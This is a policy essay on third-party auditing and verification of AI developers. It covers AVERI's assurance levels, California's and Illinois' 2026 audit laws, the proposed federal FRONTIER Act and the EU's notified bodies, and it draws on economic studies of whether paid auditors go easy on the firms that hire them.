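| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a particular system with limited access, relying heavily on what the developer tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
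| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the developer's word and judge the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer of the developer's claims for granted, across its systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the developer, with enough certainty to support an international treaty | Not yet feasible |

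The scale is useful because "independently audited" can mean many things. Readers of a level 1 audit should know that a developer that hid an unfavourable result might well not be caught. The two upper levels are research goals, because they would require auditors to verify facts about computing hardware, training and internal use that a determined company could currently conceal.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when these no longer hold. A three-year ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is poorly suited to such rapid change, and even AIUC's quarterly schedule leaves a long time between tests.

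For auditors' independence, they propose four safeguards:

- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships
- standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, in either direction
- new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit

Another proposal would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors.

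AVERI discloses who funds it. It had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by January 2026, according to Kahn, and its donors include AIUC and Fathom, the non-profit that promotes private verification. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no serving executives have. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered free credits for using their models. AVERI accepts such credits but takes no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage writes that no donor provides a majority of the funding.

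These rules are sensible, and AVERI doesn't sell certificates. But a donor can have influence without giving more than half the money, and two of AVERI's donors want the market for private verification to grow. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC donated because it values audits that check compliance with the standards AIUC writes. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani is also an author of AVERI's paper and sits on the board of METR, which tests frontier models. Bri Treece of Fathom is another author and advises AVERI. Dean Ball, who proposed the system of competing private bodies that some states have partly adopted, is also an adviser. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they mean that support for private auditing from AIUC, Fathom and AVERI should not count as three independent opinions.

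### Health care

URAC offers separate accreditation to developers of health AI and to organisations that use it. It writes the requirements, examines applicants and charges them. Applicants gain mainly reputation, since neither Medicare nor any private payer of comparable size relies on the result.

The Joint Commission has moved more slowly, despite its much stronger position. In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, and announced that a voluntary certification would follow. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of their AI tools, monitor their performance, check them for bias and report safety problems. It applies to hospitals that use AI tools, so it would affect developers only through the questions those hospitals ask them.

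### Which schemes can shut a firm out?

| Scheme | Can a firm do without it? | Who writes the rule? | Who can overrule or remove the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, unless a particular customer insists | A joint committee of ISO and the IEC | Nobody can remove ISO; accreditors can discipline the certifiers |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, except for insurance that depends on it | AIUC, with advice from large companies | No accreditor; its insurance partner or large buyers could abandon it |
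| AEF-1 | Yes | The AI Evaluator Forum | Its members |
| AI Assurance Levels | Yes | AVERI and its co-authors propose them | AVERI's board; others are free to ignore the levels |
| URAC's AI accreditation | Yes | URAC | In practice only URAC |
| Joint Commission's AI certification | Yes | The Joint Commission, building on guidance written with the coalition | CMS supervises its hospital accreditation, but not this |

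None of these schemes is yet a de facto regulator of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest among general schemes, because large companies recognise it and several accreditors support it across borders. If customers began to require it in every contract, the body that writes the standard would hold most of the power, as is the case with electrical safety marks.

AIUC-1 is less widely accepted but has a clearer route to power. Its advisory consortium had more than 60 security chiefs and leaders from large American companies in February 2026, according to Schellman, and by the middle of the year Mindgard put the number at over 100. These advisers decide what their employers demand from software suppliers. If even a few dozen of them wrote AIUC-1 into purchasing rules, a small vendor might have no practical alternative. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, already recommends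 it to organisations whose customers press them for proof that they govern AI well.

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in a new assurance offering (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants from The Professions Cloud. Many software buyers already insist on a SOC 2 report. If they come to expect the combined version, AIUC-1 could become compulsory in practice without any company separately deciding to require it. Accountants who sign the reports answer to their profession and to state licensing boards, but AIUC, which writes half of the criteria, does not.

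The Joint Commission could act fastest, without having to persuade anyone to buy a new certificate. It accredits most American general hospitals, and CMS lets it demand more than the federal minimum. If it moved its AI guidance into its ordinary hospital standards, thousands of hospitals would have to comply, and their AI suppliers would have to help them.

AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum can only persuade, and Brundage describes using "soft pressure". Their ideas would carry more weight if someone with power over developers adopted them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start with their own purchases and set particularly strict audit requirements for AI in health and defence.

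## What powers have legislators given private AI verifiers?

Legislatures can require frontier developers to obtain a certificate, which no buyer, insurer or hospital inspector yet does. In 2026 several American states gave private verifiers a role in law, with very different powers. California will approve verifiers, but developers don't have to hire them. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year but lets them choose the auditor. A bill in Congress would go furthest by having private bodies judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

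### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and again in a 2023 paper. They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough, while companies that regulate themselves have too little reason to protect the public. Under their proposal, the government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. Regulators compete by finding cheaper or better methods, and they lose their licences if their clients miss the government's targets.

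The design depends on the government being able to measure those outcomes. Officials can count crashes of self-driving cars and compare one regulator's clients with another's, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. They would have to judge a private regulator by its methods, which requires the expertise they were short of in the first place.

Ball's framework kept the competition but made joining voluntary, and those who join get protection from some lawsuits. Fathom turned the approach into a model bill for state legislatures and calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it while a legislator carries it.

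### SB 813 lost its liability shield and became law

Some commentary says that SB 813 failed. In fact Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 together with a companion bill, as Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reported. The confusion is understandable, because little of the original bill survived. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the legislature's own analyses show what happened to it:

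- **2025.** The Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time, and these would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise.
- **January 2026.** A new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called IVOs. They could still certify and decertify models, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but the presumption had gone.
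- **June 2026.** The commission would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond it. IVOs would be "effectively super-auditors" qualified to apply the higher set, in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).
- **September 2026.** The final law has no commission, no state certificate for models and no presumption of reasonable care.

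The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7. It approved the final one by 37 to 0.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, though the website's summary still describes the abandoned commission. Under that text, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs. These are AI auditors that the agency has designated for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods for doing so. The law sets no date for designating the first one. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

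An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must manage its conflicts of interest and may not depend on the company for its operations or management. The agency must also write a procedure for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedure must cover departures from proper standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

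Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year. The report must summarise the IVO's methods and disclose relevant changes in its funding or governance. It need not include what the IVO found at any company, so legislators may not learn how often companies fail verification.

The law states that nobody needs an IVO to develop or run an AI system in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accordingly describes the framework as voluntary. The liability shield has been reduced to one sentence on lawsuits over harm from AI, under which the fact that someone has performed an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

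A defendant can therefore tell the court about its audit, much as an Illinois jury could consider the Joint Commission's standards in the *Darling* case, but the court can still find the defendant careless. The provision is oddly broad, because it refers only to an audit having taken place and does not require the system to pass or the auditor to be an IVO. A plaintiff could presumably use it too, for example to show that an audit had warned the developer about the fault that later caused the harm. A developer deciding whether to pay for an audit must therefore consider that it might not help in court.

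### California's register of auditors

The companion law regulates auditors, not developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that a company seeks only to please its customers would seem to fall outside this definition.

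Registration is closer to a listing than to accreditation. An auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditation it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a written procedure naming the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an examination, and the website must state that California endorses nobody on the list. The stricter rules apply to the audits themselves:

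- An auditor may not take on a client if a financial or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee does not count against it.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client during the previous 12 months.
- Its report must describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in the access it received.

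An earlier version of California's law also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. AVERI's researchers recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and clients, but California adopted only the one for moves from client to auditor.

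Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove the auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem. Removal ends the auditor's business in covered audits, and neither SB 813 nor the Illinois law has an equivalent penalty for ordinary auditors. But the audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the agency will depend heavily on complaints from people who have seen a report.

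Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The accounting firms entering this market, some through the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 report, will therefore answer mostly to the board that already supervises them.

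The agency estimated that the 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees are supposed to cover the cost of the final version, so each auditor's fee could be high if few register.

California has arranged to approve and register auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire any. Its 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit, and New York's law is similar. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two new laws prepare for later requirements.

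### Illinois requires an audit but approves no auditors

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a significant new obligation with "no analog in California or New York law".

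The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of each developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies. The developer must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control.

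The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must address, such as securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and managing risks from internal use. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable under any of them, so the developer writes most of the standard it is judged against. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer with a weak framework fully complied with it, and that another developer with stricter commitments deviated from them many times.

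The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it if the fee does not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes and any other reasonably necessary material. It can insist that the auditor read all of this on the developer's premises and take no copies.

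The Act gives no public body the task of accrediting, registering or removing auditors, and it does not require private accreditation. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditing has a long-established body of such rules, but frontier safety has only recent proposals such as AEF-1. If a developer hired an incompetent auditor, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a false report.

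The report must name the people who did the audit, describe their conflicts of interest and methods, and explain any material deviation. The developer must publish it with a summary within 30 days, but may first redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The copy it must send to the state has the same redactions, so Illinois officials will normally see no more of the report than the public does.

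Two features may extend the law's influence beyond Illinois. A developer's framework covers all its frontier models, wherever it trains them. And Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as strict (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement also makes the law a more likely target of a federal challenge. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, considers it more exposed than the laws of California and New York. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. They suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors some practice.

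Other states have been more cautious. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs, which limits the damage if the approach works badly, and Virginia has so far only ordered a study.

### The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of check

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. The bill would give private verifiers more authority than any American AI law does, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. It would place two separate duties on developers, which commentators can easily confuse.

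The compliance audit would apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that over the previous 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It closely copies the Illinois audit. Once a year, an outside auditor, chosen by the developer and not required to hold a licence, would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Unlike in Illinois, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not lower its standard below them.

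An IVO would assess only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The IVO would need a federal licence and would judge whether the framework and the developer's actual precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequacy as reducing risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of each.

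Weighing a model's risks against its benefits is far harder than checking whether a company kept its promises. Two competent IVOs could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether a small chance of mass death outweighs faster medical research. Each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate before granting the licence. The IVO would then make the first judgement in each case. The courts would have to decide whether Congress may lawfully delegate this much authority.

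The assessment would run on a tight timetable:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft that officials never see.
2. Within 14 days the developer explains how it will correct any faults. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough.
3. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
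4. If it concludes that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The IVO could not itself stop a model. After a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days by a provisional order, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This resembles the backchecks that Medicare used for hospitals, although the bill makes the extra assessment optional and does not require a sample.

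The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it misled the government about its methods, seriously departed from them, lost its independence from the AI industry or failed to keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems. It may also encourage IVOs to recommend every conceivable precaution, since only the developer pays for them.

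The threat of revoking an IVO's license is credible only if other IVOs could take over its work. GAO would therefore report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out of the market and how independent they are of the AI industry. The duty to hire an IVO would start one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients, so it would never start if no applicant qualified.

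Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Carelessness would not be enough for a claim, and the owners of destroyed property could recover nothing from the IVO. This immunity would leave the licence as the main means of disciplining IVOs.

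The bill leaves most details of IVOs' independence to regulations. It bans payment by results for compliance auditors but does not extend the ban to IVOs.

It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably override the Illinois audit, the only state audit that is mandatory for frontier developers. California's laws, which leave audits optional, might largely survive because AB 1405 places its duties on auditors and SB 813 requires nothing of developers.

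### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has used private verifiers in product law for decades. Under its AI Act, a member state can designate a certifier as a "notified body" to examine certain high-risk AI systems. The certifier usually shows its competence through accreditation by the national accreditor. Where the Act requires a notified body's certificate, a company cannot lawfully sell the system without it, so a notified body can block a product more directly than a verifier could under any of the American texts. A notified body must also carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, while an American IVO would have immunity.

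The EU's AI Act gives outside verifiers a narrow role. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system. Examination by outside organisations, called notified bodies, is mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices that already need it. Notified bodies have no role in approving frontier models, which the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

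| Verifier | Who sets the standard? | Who chooses and pays it? | Legal effect of its work | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVO, California (SB 813) | The IVO proposes its methods; the state agency identifies criteria | The company, if it wants one | A court may consider an audit under an identified standard as evidence | The state agency |
| Registered auditor, California (AB 1405) | State law and recognised industry standards | The audited company | Depends on the law that calls for the audit | The state agency; for accountants, mainly their licensing board |
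| Auditor, Illinois (SB 315) | Largely the developer, within ten subjects set by law | The developer | Having no audit is a violation; a bad report does not block a model | Nobody except the developer |
| Compliance auditor, FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, above a federal minimum | The developer | As in Illinois | Nobody except the developer |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act (bill) | The IVO, with federal approval of its plan | The developer hires it; regulations would govern its funding | Can trigger federal emergency action | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
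| Notified body, EU AI Act | EU law and technical standards | The provider of the system | No lawful sale without its certificate, where the Act requires one | The member state's authority |

None of the American verifiers is yet a de facto regulator of frontier developers. Illinois comes closest in one respect, because from 2028 a large developer will need an auditor. But no single auditor can keep a developer off the market, and a developer that dislikes its auditor can replace it the following year with anyone who meets a loosely worded test of competence. If all competent auditors refused the work, the developer would face a fine but could keep selling its models.

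### Who supports these laws, and who objects

Fathom told California's senators that independent verification organizations (IVOs) could adapt their oversight to new technology faster than fixed rules could, and it cited precedents in financial reporting, cybersecurity and green building. The first two are weak precedents because the Financial Accounting Standards Board and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards and frameworks but do not check whether companies follow them. NIST is also a federal agency. LEED, the private label for green buildings, is the closest match to an IVO.

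The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both California bills and saw them as complementary. By the summer, AI safety groups also supported SB 813. Its opponents in January included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies. TechNet preferred national and international standards to a separate Californian scheme. It also complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives", which was a reasonable objection once the bill no longer included the presumption of reasonable care.

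The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic are among the supporters of legislation on outside verification. Anthropic has changed its position on how soon verification should be compulsory. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require third-party tests but thought it was too early to say which ones. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted government to treat frontier models like aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would block models that failed.

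Anthropic's accompanying proposal is stricter than the Illinois law in one important way. The evaluator itself would publish a review of the developer's risk report, saying whether it disagreed with the main claims and commenting on anything the developer had removed. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator wrote, except to protect confidential information. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal, since a company that already pays for outside tests has less to lose from a rule that makes its competitors pay for them too.

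The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, is among the opponents. Objections to compulsory audits are strongest in Illinois, where developers must find a competent auditor by 2028 but no authority has said who is competent. California's agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by the day the Illinois duty begins, so Illinois developers may end up consulting California's list, though it may still be empty then.

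## Do verifiers go easy on the firms that pay them?

Illinois will let a frontier developer choose and pay its own auditor, and California will let companies pay the IVOs that assess them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this arrangement the key flaw in current plans for private verification, because a verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Most verification works this way, so economists have had many chances to study whether it makes verifiers lenient. Their models show when a paid verifier would gain by cheating, and an experiment with Indian factories measured what auditors did when someone other than the factory chose and paid them.

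### A certificate can say little even if nobody lies

A certifier can serve its own interests without issuing false certificates. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a lone certifier that learns a product's quality and decides how much to publish. Under certain conditions, the certifier earns the most by revealing only that the product meets some minimum standard.

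An example shows why. Suppose sellers offer goods worth anything from $0 to $100, every value is equally likely, and only the seller knows the true one. Without a certifier, buyers would pay the average, $50. A certifier then offers to certify any good worth more than $0 for a $49 fee. Buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it. So every seller pays the fee, even the owner of a $100 good, who sells it for $50 and keeps $1. The certifier takes nearly all the money, and buyers know no more than before.

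This result is extreme and depends on the certifier having no rival. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure, though it also has less welcome effects. A lone certifier may also reveal more if a seller's costs depend on quality. Asseyer and Weksler (2024) analysed that case in *Certification Design with Common Values* and found that a profit-maximising certifier still provides only partial disclosure.

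Real labels are often this coarse. UL, the electrical safety laboratory, typically keeps its exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*. The voluntary American Energy Star label shows only that an appliance uses little energy, while a compulsory label gives the amount. The reason can be innocent, since a manufacturer with middling results may volunteer for a pass mark but refuse to have its score published. But a buyer who sees only a pass mark cannot tell whether the firm passed by a wide margin or almost any firm would have passed.

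### When honesty pays

A verifier is captured when it serves the firms it judges instead of the people who rely on its judgement. Whether it resists depends on what it would lose. Suppose it earns a profit of f every year for as long as people trust it, and values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. Its future profit is then worth

δf + δ²f + δ³f + … = δf / (1 − δ).

A client now wants a certificate that it does not deserve. Granting it is worth b to the verifier, which may be a bribe, a fee it would otherwise lose or the cost of tests it can skip. With probability p the truth comes out, and the verifier loses all its future profit. Honesty pays as long as

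b ≤ p × δf / (1 − δ).

For example, a verifier with a yearly profit of $2 million and δ = 0.9 values its future profit at $18 million. If a lenient certificate has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, leniency is worthwhile for any gain above $0.9 million. If the chance is 50 per cent, the gain must exceed $9 million.

The condition simplifies one derived in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004). In Strausz's model, buyers always discover the true quality after using the product and never again trust a certifier that lied, so p is 1. Even then, in the simplest case, where testing costs nothing and bribes reach the certifier in full, no fee can keep a certifier honest unless the certifier values next period's income at 85 per cent or more of this period's.

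High fees help keep certifiers honest because they give them more to lose. Strausz found that the fee needed for honesty can exceed what a monopolist would otherwise charge. By the same reasoning, Strausz warned that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting, could make auditors easier to capture by reducing their future income. But consulting contracts are also a discreet way to reward a lenient auditor, as critics alleged of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Separating the two services therefore reduces both the reward for leniency and the income an auditor risks by being lenient, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect matters more.

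Clients seldom need to offer a bribe, since they can threaten to leave. If a client supplies a share s of the verifier's profit, and the verifier could not replace it, refusing the certificate costs s × δf / (1 − δ). Substituting this for b reduces the condition to s ≤ p. A verifier with five equal clients therefore stays honest only if a lenient certificate has at least a one in five chance of coming to light, while one with a hundred equal clients needs only a one in a hundred chance. There are very few frontier developers, so a verifier that specialises in them would need a relatively high chance of detection to stay honest.

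### An experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

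The rules did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Auditors could hardly have taken all the measurements at that price. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

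The researchers and the regulator then tried something else. They took all 473 plants that appeared to need such an audit around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
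3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not when or where they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year the colleges took readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit. The colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously in the range from 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant passes without looking remarkable:

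| Particle readings just below the limit | In auditors' reports | In backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Several auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at those that had hired them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement.

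Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because they discharged less into water. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from a truthful report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly for plants far above the limit. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less under a regulator that never punished anyone.

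Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one. The bonus for accuracy may have contributed, since auditors working under the new rules reported pollution levels about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when it began in the second year. But it began for all of these auditors at the same time, so other changes between the two years could also explain some of the rise.

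The experiment therefore does not show that a central fund for paying auditors would, on its own, cut false reports by 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency will still win business, even when a central fund pays them. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the figures. And if the fee is below the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor will cut corners. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

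The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the backchecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat eventually changed its scheme in response to the study, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025, India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules, which adopt one part of the package and leave another open. The rules will assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors with earlier ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules leave fees to guidelines that the central government may issue, and Mongabay India points out that they do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. Law and Other Things' *The Environment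 Audit Rules, 2025* adds that the rules are unclear about who holds which powers, and criticises their lack of transparency.

### Smaller effects in bonds and factories

Auditors who invent measurements are an extreme case. Where verifiers do real work, the firm's money seems to have a smaller influence.

Bond ratings provide a natural test, because the two main American agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds at different times. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A general improvement in the economy cannot explain the change,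 because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices, according to Jiang and colleagues. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, as measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit.

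A higher rating may still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that companies share more private information with agencies they hire. It found that the more optimistic ratings of agencies paid by issuers predicted higher future profits. These agencies also became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting defaults after they began to charge issuers. Both studies can be right, since an agency may learn more from a client and also rate it more leniently. Jiang and colleagues' finding about weaker borrowers fits either explanation, because private information may matter most for them. The link with higher fees is harder to explain by better information alone.

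*Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) also makes a theoretical case for letting the seller request certification. In its model, a seller's request signals that the product is good, which benefits society more than when a buyer uses certification to inspect the product. But a seller can request an audit without choosing the auditor. In Gujarat, plants under the new rules still had to submit an audit, but someone else chose the auditor.

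Factory audits come closest to everyday certification. Clothing and electronics brands hire "social auditors" to check suppliers for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

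*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, adjusting for features such as the number of earlier audits and whether the visit was announced. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

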